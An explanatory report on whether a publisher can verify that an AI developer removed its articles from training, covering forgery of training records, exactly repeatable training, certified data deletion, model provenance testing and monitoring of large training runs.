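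The search would take a lot of computation in the publisher's case. Each batch the developer tries takes as much computation as a training step, and about 9,500 of the original 100,000 steps used the articles. With 11 tries per affected step, the developer would already have used more computation than honest retraining requires.

Whether a difference of 10⁻⁶ matters depends on how large the differences are when someone repeats an honest step. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues made this comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four small models on tables, images and film reviews, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. They repeated the honest steps ten times to measure the normal rounding error, then forged steps with methods from earlier research.

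| What the developer replaced | Number format | Error from forging, compared with the largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One item in 2,000 | 32-bit | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One item in 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same to 10 times as large |

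A verifier who knows the normal rounding error would therefore catch a developer that replaced whole batches. A developer that replaced only one item in a batch would be much less likely to be caught, because the other items stay the same and mask the difference. This is especially true with bfloat16, a compact number format often used for large models.

The results for single items varied so much partly because items differ in how strongly they affect the model. Once a model predicts an item well, the item's gradient is small, and the developer can substitute any other item with a small gradient. Early in training, the gradients are larger and good substitutes are hard to find. A verifier who suspects forgery should therefore re-run some early steps.

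Suliman and colleagues also prove that, for a standard type of simple network, no two different items have the same gradient, so a developer cannot perfectly forge a batch of one. Larger batches can have infinitely many perfect forgeries if pixels may take any value. But the brightness of a pixel in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a verifier would reject a picture with any other values. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a perfect forgery made of valid pictures, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. Text is probably no easier to forge, since a document has to consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and should also read like something a person wrote.

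Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar conclusion by calculating how rare suitable substitutes are. Under fairly mild assumptions, the share of possible items whose gradient lies within *ε* of a target shrinks at least as fast as *ε*^((*d*−*r*)/2). Here *d* is the number of values that describe an item, and *r* is roughly the number of ways to change the item that hardly affect its gradient. If *d* − *r* is 20, dividing *ε* by ten divides this upper bound by ten billion. A forger would have to use very unusual items, and a statistical test of the batches could expose them.

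This reasoning is less reassuring for a corpus taken from the web, because it assumes that the data does not cluster around particular items. If another site has republished one of the publisher's articles, the copy is an ordinary document with almost the same gradient as the original. The developer could list the copy in place of the original, and neither a re-run nor a test for unusual documents would probably reveal the swap. The publisher would need to search the declared corpus for near-duplicates to find the copy.

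### How much error to allow

Honest re-runs differ because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs split them differently. Training software may also test several ways to do a calculation and pick the fastest at that moment, so even one machine can give slightly different results from run to run.

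A verifier who sets the tolerance too low will accuse honest developers. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures errors of about 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 GPU and sets the tolerance there. An honest developer that trained the same model on a Tesla V100 could fail the check, because errors between the two chips reached 10⁻⁶. But if the verifier raises the tolerance to allow for unknown hardware, some forgeries will pass.

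Any such allowance could hide the replacement of the publisher's articles, because they are spread thinly. A typical affected step used one article among 10,000 documents. Even if that article's gradient were ten times as long as the average gradient of the batch, replacing the article would change the step by only about 0.1%. Rounding can change a single number in bfloat16 by up to 0.4%. These errors partly cancel out over many numbers, so the replacement might still be visible, but no one has tested this on a model of commercial size. If it is not visible, re-running 50 steps would no longer be almost certain to catch a developer that kept all 10,000 articles.

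Su and colleagues try to make the tolerance more precise instead of removing it. In their scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, the model's owner first has the same training done on several kinds of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. The verifier later compares gradients instead of parameters, because other parts of the update can hide differences. It also checks the whole range of differences instead of one total, which could hide a large change in a few places. With fixed settings, the scheme wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. An attacker who knew the rules and adapted to them never got past it, but did get past proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each. The scheme still catches only deviations large enough to show up in the gradients, and the effect of one article among 10,000 may be too small.

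A stricter approach is to allow no error at all. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues defend this approach because the same software, random seed and hardware should always give the same result. Any difference would then indicate cheating, and existing forging methods always leave a difference. Suliman and colleagues agree that this works if the verifier has the original type of hardware. When they turned off the automatic choice of methods, repeated runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types still differed.

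### Training that others can repeat exactly

If honest re-runs always matched to the last bit, the developer could no longer blame a small difference on rounding. The existence proof by Thudi and colleagues would not apply either, because it needs a tolerance above zero, and they assume rounding makes that tolerance unavoidable.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical training results on different types of GPU. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally, two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and round differently, as 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded numbers close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

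The method is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the developer's result unless an auditor challenges it. To challenge it, an auditor repeats the training and builds a Merkle tree of the saved states. If its root differs from the developer's, the two parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first state on which they disagree. For 100,000 saved states, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the disputed step to tell whether the developer or the auditor is wrong.

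Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three types of Nvidia GPU by training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The weights matched exactly in every case. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The logs are the bigger obstacle. For GPT-2, they took up about 20 megabytes for each step of only 512 tokens. If the logs grew in proportion to the text, a corpus of a billion documents with 1,000 tokens each would need about 40 petabytes, even for this small model. Almost all of that storage would be wasted, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step. The method also does not yet cover training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large models.

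A dishonest developer could try to manipulate the rounding log. But this would only let it choose among slightly different models trained on the same declared data, so it could not use the log to hide an article.

Another approach is to make every machine add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library, RepOps, that does this, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat a training step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. The order of the data depends only on the random seed and the list of documents, not on how many machines took part, so one computer can reproduce a step that a cluster carried out.

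This consistency slows training a lot. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Open-1B method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. If costs rose in proportion, retraining the publisher's example model would cost $260 million to $340 million instead of $50 million.

Rhyner and colleagues reduced the extra time by making the order of addition irrelevant. Rounding causes a problem only if a running total has more digits than the chip can keep. They worked with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that the chip's ordinary sums are usually exact. Their software checks whether a sum is certain to be exact and recalculates it more carefully if not. In tests of 200 steps on a model with eight billion parameters, AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical results. On AMD chips, the method made each step take 12% to 60% longer for larger inputs and up to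 77% longer for smaller ones. An increase of 12% to 60% would raise the cost of the $50 million retraining to between $56 million and $80 million. Nobody has yet used the method for a full training run.

The overhead is much lower if the verifier can use the same type of chip as the developer. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, in a mode that gives the same result every time but doesn't match results from other hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. At least one leading developer has therefore accepted the overhead for its own reasons, which may include easier debugging.

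Verifiers may eventually not need the same chips as the developer either. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents software that reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The developer does not have to change its training code, and the verifier only has to know which GPU the developer used. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but a verifier would also have to reproduce the other operations.

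### Taking the choice of batches away from the developer

Re-running the training exactly shows that certain batches produced certain parameters, but not that the developer chose those batches honestly. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limitation, because it can show that the developer calculated each step correctly even if the developer picked every batch to imitate the old model.

Choi and colleagues close most of this gap by requiring that the hashes of all the documents determine the order of the data. This rule exposes later edits to the list. It also prevents a developer from designing a document to imitate a particular step, because the developer has to fix the documents before it knows what the parameters will be at that step.

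Under this rule, a developer that wants to pass off its old model as a new one would have to carry out a real retraining run and add the articles without declaring them. It would then have done the retraining it wanted to avoid, and would gain only the value of the articles. A developer that planned to cheat from the start could still leave the articles off its list and add them secretly during the original run. The verifier would then have to detect the additions by re-running training steps.

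In *zkUnlearner*, Wang and colleagues propose that the developer instead select batches with a verifiable random function. This program uses a secret key to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. Others can check the proof, and the developer cannot choose the number. This leaves a forger with far fewer options. If a dataset has 1,024 items, including one to be removed, a developer that chooses freely can form more than 10²³ different batches of ten from the rest. With publicly checkable randomness, it gets only about 103 batches in each pass through the data and must use them as generated. Wang and colleagues do not prove that the remaining chance of a close match is negligible, because it depends on the model, the data and the tolerance.

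Random selection does not help if the dataset contains a second item with nearly the same gradient as the removed one, because even an honest developer will eventually train on it. *zkUnlearner* therefore includes a search for such items. Before each step, the developer calculates the gradient of the removed item and of every item in the batch, then proves in zero knowledge which items' gradients are within a set distance of the removed item's. Unlike a search for similar wording, this could also find documents that are worded differently but have the same effect on the model.

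In the publisher's case, the search would require the developer to calculate the gradients of all 10,000 articles at each of the 100,000 steps. That is a billion gradients, as many as the training itself requires. The developer would then have to prove the comparisons.

It is also unclear what should happen to the items the search finds. Wang and colleagues suggest removing them too, but warn that this could infringe the rights of whoever supplied them and that malicious data owners could abuse such removals. For example, if two newspapers printed the same agency report and only one wanted it removed, the search would also flag the other's copy.

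### Why the timing of the record matters

Researchers still disagree about how much error a verifier should allow, but the research supports relying much more on records made before a dispute than on records produced after it. Once the publisher has named its articles, a developer without earlier commitments knows exactly what to hide. It can choose substitutes, rearrange batches and claim to have used whatever hardware would explain the remaining errors. If it had committed to its documents, their order, its software and its saved states before the request, it would have had to guess which articles to hide.

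Small removals are the hardest to check, even with good records. If training were exactly repeatable, a verifier could recognise the effect of a single article, but would still have to repeat nearly the whole run to find the step that used it. Donaghy and colleagues propose having many volunteers repeat a few steps each. Volunteers could do this because Donaghy and colleagues published all of their training data, which a developer with a private corpus is unlikely to do.

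## Can hidden copies and derived models be ruled out?

If volunteers repeat every step of the developer's retraining and confirm that it did not use the publisher's articles, they have checked only one model. The articles may still be on a backup drive, another team may still be running the old model, and a business partner may have copies of both. Such copies are easy to hide. The text of 10,000 articles takes up about 50 megabytes, which fits on any phone, and an old model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

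No technical test can rule out hidden copies of ordinary digital data. Researchers have found two exceptions, but neither suits a corpus that a developer has already collected and used for training.

### Why nobody can prove that ordinary data is gone

A verifier could design a deletion test, a series of questions for the developer's computers to answer. An honest developer deletes the articles and runs the test. A cheating developer copies the articles to a spare drive, unplugs it, and then does exactly what the honest developer did. Its computers give the same answers, so it passes any test the honest developer would pass, however hard the questions are. A zero-knowledge proof or an attestation can show what a computer did with the articles, but not that nobody had copied them beforehand.

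Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encrypted data to papers in a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened can't read the papers, even if they get the key later. But someone who claims to have deleted an encrypted file may have kept a copy, which they can decrypt once they have the key.

This argument assumes that the developer can copy the data and has somewhere to store the copy. Proofs of secure erasure leave the developer nowhere to store a copy, and quantum encryption makes the data impossible to copy.

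### Filling a device's memory

A proof of secure erasure shows that a device has overwritten its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the idea for small devices, such as industrial sensors, that may contain malicious software.

1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold.
2. The device writes these bits over everything in its memory.
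3. The device sends the bits back, and the verifier checks that they match.

The device cannot compress random bits, so if it keeps 80 bits of its old contents, it has no room for 80 of the new ones and has to guess them. The chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in 10²⁴.

Perito and Tsudik assume that the verifier knows how much memory the device has and that nobody has modified the hardware. They also assume that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. Otherwise, it could store the random bits on another device and retrieve them when needed.

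Verifiers can enforce this silence by jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal enclosure. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) use timing instead in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks and measures how long each reply takes. A distant accomplice cannot answer fast enough, because no signal travels faster than light. For example, a reply that arrives within a millionth of a second of the request must come from within 150 metres.

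These methods scale badly to a data centre. Sending enough random data to fill 100 petabytes of storage would take about three months at 100 gigabits per second. The verifier would also have to know about every drive, and the developer could keep one disconnected and not disclose it.

More fundamentally, the test shows only that the device no longer holds the data. That is enough for removing malicious software, but the developer could have copied the articles elsewhere before the test began. The method would better suit a publisher that lends out its archive on a sealed machine and wants to wipe the machine when it comes back.

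### Certified deletion with quantum particles

Broadbent and Islam's method makes copying physically impossible because it stores bits in quantum particles, and nobody can make a perfect copy of a particle in an unknown state. Each particle can carry a bit in either of two encodings. Reading the particle in the way that matches its encoding reveals the bit, while reading it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

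Suppose the publisher sends the developer an encrypted article in this form. The publisher encodes some particles in the first way and the rest in the second, and keeps secret which are which. The bits in the first group help to scramble the article, while those in the second serve only as a check.

To delete the article, the developer reads every particle in the second way, which destroys the bits needed to unscramble it, and sends the results to the publisher. If the results match the check bits, the publisher knows that the developer can never recover the article, even with the key. If the developer instead reads all the particles in the first way to save the article, it gets random results for the check bits. With 100 check bits and no allowance for equipment errors, it would pass the publisher's check about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

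*Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) points out that the original scheme needs a new secret key for every message, and that each key must be at least as long as its message. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) presents versions with reusable public keys, including one in which the two sides exchange only ordinary, non-quantum messages. It also considers deletion certificates that anyone could check, which would be useful to a regulator because checking a certificate in the original scheme requires secret information.

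For AI training, the main obstacle is that the guarantee covers only data the developer has never decrypted. The developer has to decrypt an article to train a model on it in the usual way, and can then save an ordinary copy. Broadbent and Islam suggest that future schemes might allow some computation on encrypted data, but that would not help with articles the developer has already collected from the web.

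### Destroying the encryption keys

A more practical method is to store data only in encrypted form and delete it by destroying the key. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) call this "cryptographic erase". It takes a fraction of a second and makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on forgotten backup drives. For cloud storage it may be the only workable method, because customers cannot access the physical disks.

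In the July 2025 draft of the NIST guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) set strict conditions for erasing data by destroying its encryption key. The organisation must have encrypted all the data before storing it and must destroy every copy of the key. If it turned on encryption after saving sensitive data, or does not know whether it did, it should use another method. A key that survives in a backup or with a third party could unlock the data later, so the organisation must be very confident about where its keys have been. In the final version, from September 2025, NIST clarified when an organisation may be able to rely on keys managed outside the storage device.

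These guidelines help an honest organisation keep its data from strangers who might get hold of its old disks. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that the organisation knows where its sensitive information is, but a verifier cannot assume this. A cheating developer could copy a 32-byte key even more easily than the articles.

The publisher could make this method more effective by having a trustee hold the key from the start. The developer would have to request access for each training run, and the trustee would log each request. When the licence ended, the trustee would destroy the key. This would make forgotten encrypted backups unreadable, but it would not affect unencrypted copies that the developer made during training or the models it trained.

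### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Copies of public datasets often outlast the originals. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers to see how researchers used three datasets of faces and people. The creators of two of these datasets had withdrawn them in April 2019 after criticism over privacy and ethics. The two were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of face photographs, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus.

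| What the researchers found after the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still available from two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on the data | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a sample of about 20% | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was representative, papers from 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives about 365 times. The researchers could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but its use continued because derived versions were still in circulation. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes a derived version of MS-Celeb-1M, a cleaned subset that a group at Imperial College London offered for a competition in 2019, along with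 models trained on it.

The creators' explanations may have contributed to this. Microsoft said only that it had taken its dataset down "because the research challenge is over", and did not tell anyone to stop using it. The dataset's licence, which allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, also had little effect. Peng and colleagues found 18 repositories that offered models trained on the data under licences permitting commercial use.

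Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using it in December 2022, compared with the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues had identified. But the 2023 paper searched by name, so it would have missed projects that did not mention the dataset.

These datasets were free to download, so they probably spread much further than a developer's private corpus would. But researchers name the datasets they use in published papers, which made it possible to count the copies. A count like this would miss a company that quietly kept a private copy. Peng and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds and mostly did not examine use outside published research.

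### What can descend from the articles

Even if the developer deletes every copy of the publisher's articles, it may still have things it made from them:

- Fine-tuned versions of the old model start from its parameters, so they inherit much of what it learned from the articles. The developer or its customers may have made hundreds of them.
- A model trained on the old model's answers inherits none of its parameters but can still learn facts and phrasing from it. The developer could truthfully prove that none of the articles were in the new model's training data.
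- Synthetic data is text that a model has written for use in training. If the old model paraphrased the articles, a search for matching wording would miss the results.
- Embeddings can represent the meaning of a text as well as the features of a face. A developer may keep them in a search index, separate from both the articles and the model.
- Published weights may be on the computers of thousands of people whom the developer cannot identify.

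People who build on a model may not realise that a dispute over its data could affect them. Peng and colleagues found online discussions in which developers said that almost everyone assumes a dataset's licence does not apply to models trained on it. A representative of Keras, a popular software library, said that trained models generally have their own licence, but added that this was not legal advice.

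### Tracing one model to another

Outsiders can sometimes detect a fine-tuned version of a model by comparing its outputs with those of the original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that requires only sending prompts to both models. The verifier gives both the same short, random texts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and counts how often their next tokens match.

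Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the verifier repeats the comparison with several control models that do not descend from the original. For example, the suspected model might agree with the original on 550 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 350. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance. The verifier concludes that the suspected model descends from the original only if it agrees with the original significantly more often than with every control.

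Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with 30 million to four billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the models the test identified as descendants really were, and it found 80% to 90% of the descendants.

A larger share of the test's matches would be false in a search of all public models, where descendants of any one model are rare. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from the disputed one. If the test finds 85% of the descendants and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag 85 descendants and 198 unrelated models. The verifier should therefore treat a match as a reason to request training records, not as proof.

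Unrelated models can also resemble each other if they were trained on similar data, and the statistical test does not guard against this. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real connection. Nikolić and colleagues did not try to counter developers who deliberately disguise a model, for instance by adding noise to its answers. They designed the test for light modifications such as fine-tuning, so it may work less well on a model trained from scratch on another model's answers.

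Deleting the original model also leaves the verifier with nothing to compare suspected descendants with. The verifier should therefore record the model's answers to a large set of secret prompts before the developer deletes it. The verifier could then compare these answers with those of any model that appears later, provided the developer answered with the real model and does not learn the prompts.

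### How far deletion orders reach

Orders and settlements differ in which derived data and models they cover. The FTC's Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that came even partly from the data. Read literally, that includes synthetic data and models trained on another model's answers. The Everalbum order covered models developed with users' biometric information, and it is less clear whether that would have included a new model trained only on an old one's answers. Anthropic's settlement with authors does not cover any models.

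Even a broad order mainly binds the company it names. The OkCupid settlement, for instance, did not bind Clarifai. Deletion notices like those the FTC required Rite Aid to send are useful, but a recipient that ignores one has not violated any order against it.

### Declared and undeclared copies

The publisher could ask the developer for a list of every dataset, backup, encryption key and model that contained or came from its articles, along with everyone who received them. An auditor can check the items on the list by inspecting a listed drive, looking up which model a fine-tuned version started from, and asking a partner whether its own list matches.

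The auditor can also estimate how many copies a careless developer has overlooked, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the developer's staff find 20 copies and the auditor, searching independently, finds 15, of which 12 are also on the staff's list. The staff have found 80% of the auditor's copies, so they have probably found about 80% of all copies, which suggests a total of 25. The two searches together found 23, so about two are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, and it fails if the developer has deliberately hidden some.

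Outsiders need a surprise inspection, an informant or luck to find a deliberately hidden copy. The threat of penalties can make hiding one less attractive, but it doesn't help outsiders find it. However, a developer gains little from articles it only stores. To benefit from them, it would usually have to train another model, and a large training run is much harder to hide than a 50-megabyte file.

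## Would monitoring of large training runs make removal checkable?

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and only a few companies make those chips. Researchers are designing ways for rival states to check each other's large runs, mainly so that those states could agree on limits for the most powerful AI systems. Regulators could use some of the same methods on companies in their own countries. These methods could help show that the developer had not secretly trained another large model on the publisher's articles. They would not find stored files, and they would probably miss a small training run.

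### Chips that log fingerprints of a model

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a four-part system in which AI chips keep evidence of the models they help train.

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and hashes it. The chip stores the hash where its owner cannot change it, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
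2. The developer keeps a training record of every run. For each logged hash, it must produce a record of a run that would have led to those weights.
3. Inspectors examine randomly chosen chips. They check the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. Governments track the chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer cannot build up a secret stock.

If the developer secretly trained a second model on the publisher's articles, its chips would hold hashes that match none of its declared runs. The developer could submit a false record to explain the hashes, and the verifier would then need a method such as proof-of-training-data to show that the record was false.

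Inspectors would need to examine only a small fraction of a developer's chips to find a large training run. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a $50 million run would occupy about 2,850 of them for a year. Shavit assumes that each chip logs a hash every ten days on average, so a chip in the run has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 2.7% chance of holding evidence of the run. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding the evidence if they examined 84 chips over the year, or seven a month.

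Detecting smaller runs takes far more inspections. A run the size of GPT-3's, a language model from 2020, would occupy only ten modern chips for a year. To catch such a run among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year. Shavit estimates that finding every run of about 10²⁵ operations in the world would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

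The system covers only chips with the logging software. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Some organisations use these chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish such work from training and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt.

### Declared and undeclared work

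*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The verifier has to check that the developer has described its declared work accurately, and that no undeclared work is running on chips in known or hidden data centres.

A deletion proof covers only declared work, so it can be valid even if the developer trains another model on the publisher's articles in a different building. Searching for undeclared work could close this gap, at least for large runs. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

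They describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers. In principle, each could verify compliance on its own if states developed it fully.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity | States may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and look for differences from the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
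| Analog sensors | Verifiers measure power use, for example, and compare it with the declared work | Verifiers probably need separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Third parties have difficulty checking the findings |

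States could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence soonest, because these need little new technology. They are also the only layers likely to help with the publisher's stored files, since an employee may know about a portable drive that sensors on chips will not detect.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a verifier could rule out undeclared work on known chips by auditing computing time the way a financial auditor checks money. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier checks the entries and adds up the chip-hours they explain. If the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the verifier can conclude that none took place on those chips.

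In the publisher's case, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. A $50 million run takes 25 million of them, or just under 3%. The verifier would therefore have to account for more than 97% of the chips' time to rule out a secret run of that size. A developer with 10,000 chips would use more than a quarter of a year's capacity on the same run, which would be much harder to hide.

A developer could hide a secret run by overstating the computation used for the work listed in its register. To detect this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the verifier re-run parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides consider secure enough not to leak the code, data or weights. The developer would supply the material for the chosen parts, and the verifier would confirm that they produced the stated results and took the stated amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart call this shared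 infrastructure "a tall order", because rival states would both have to trust its hardware.

They also suggest a method that does not require anyone to look at code or data. The verifier could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model to answer customers' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the updates that a large training run requires. This would help rule out a full retraining on the publisher's articles, but the developer could still fine-tune an existing model on them, because 128 chips are more than enough for that.

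### A design for parties that do not trust each other

Logging by chips has a weakness in a treaty because one country may have to trust chips that the other made. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes monitoring the network cables instead. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and presents the 2026 design as a working draft. The design assumes that both sides are states with the world's best hackers.

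1. Tap the cables. A simple device on each network cable into or out of a group of servers hashes all the traffic, without interpreting it. The verifier receives only the hashes. A glass splitter sends the developer an identical copy, so that it can recompute the hashes and make sure the device is not leaking its secrets.
2. Keep the originals. The developer stores the traffic itself, or everything it needs to reproduce the traffic exactly. It also writes a list stating which hashes belong to which piece of work. The verifier's hashes serve as a commitment to the traffic.
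3. Pick random samples. At any later time, the verifier names some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. Re-run the samples in an isolated room. The room is inside the developer's own data centre, cut off from every network except for tightly controlled links. It holds at least three sets of computers. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. Each set checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation. A short verdict leaves the room only if all three sets agree.

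If the developer cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If a re-run gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause might be a technical fault.

The number of checks a verifier needs does not depend on how much work the data centre does. If the developer misreports a share *p* of the work, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one misreported item is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 300 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the work is misreported. After 3,000, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

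The verifier can also decide what to look for long after the work was done. Cankaya suggests running AI programs in the isolated room to judge, for example, what kind of data the developer did or did not train on. This could help the publisher, because a deletion request usually comes after training. A program written in response to the request could search the samples for the publisher's articles.

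But keeping the originals conflicts with deleting the articles if the traffic from the old training run includes them, as it may. A developer that honestly destroyed every copy would then fail any later check on those hashes. The rules would need an exception for such deletions, which a dishonest developer could abuse to destroy other evidence. One solution would be for the computers in the isolated room to check that the data behind certain hashes consists of the publisher's articles before the developer destroys that data.

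Training is also harder to monitor this way than inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions. A group of a few hundred chips can do inference without exchanging much data with other groups, so a verifier can tap its outside connections fairly cheaply. In a large training run, many groups constantly exchange updates at very high speed, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the fast internal links, probably recording only random samples of the traffic.

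### A zero-knowledge proof for the largest runs

The isolated room would be unnecessary if the developer could prove its claims cryptographically. Cankaya regards the room as a backup plan until such proofs improve. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a suitable system could be ready for a first deployment in about three years. It would cover pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset.

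Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, while taps hash the messages between servers. The auditor then chooses a step, and the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that the results match the hashes.

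The developer avoids most of the computation by proving only a sample of each result. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training, produces another large table. The auditor picks 4,605 of its entries at random, and the developer proves that it calculated those correctly. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that sampling makes the proof about 82,000 times smaller than one covering every entry.

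The cost estimates are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters, and assume that training costs $100 million. The extra work during training would cost between $2 million and $10 million. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The auditor would request very few of these proofs. In one example, ten of them and about 10,600 smaller proofs cost about $326,000 in total.

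Very little of this system exists. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that requiring chips to give exactly repeatable results slowed the training of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by between 1.6% and 8.2%, depending on the length of the texts. The figures for the system's other overheads are largely estimates. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a full language model in the number formats that AI chips use. If that proved impossible, the system would need to be redesigned.

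The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading developers now rely on these techniques.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also calculate how easily an auditor would notice undeclared data. Let *α* be the amount of data the developer really used divided by the amount it declared. If the auditor checks *Q* random items of training data against the declared dataset, the probability of finding a mismatch is

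1 − *α*^(−*Q*)

If the developer used twice as much data as it declared, seven checks give a 99% chance of revealing it. If it used 10% more, the auditor needs 49. The publisher's articles would add only 0.001% to the corpus, so the auditor would have to check about 460,000 documents. These checks are meant to enforce limits on total computation, so an extra 0.001% does not matter for their purpose.

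### What monitoring would tell the publisher

These systems are meant to detect training runs large enough to concern a government. The publisher wants to know what happened to 10,000 articles, which involve far less computing and storage than such a run.

| The publisher's question | What a verifier could find out |
|---|---|
| Did the developer really carry out the retraining it declared? | Yes, by matching logged hashes or network traffic to the training record |
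| Did the retraining include all 10,000 articles? | Probably, by re-running about 50 steps, if one article has a visible effect on a step |
| Did it include one particular article? | Not without re-running nearly the whole training |
| Did the developer secretly train another large model on the articles? | Probably, if the verifier can account for nearly all of its chips |
| Did it fine-tune a model on the articles? | Almost certainly not |
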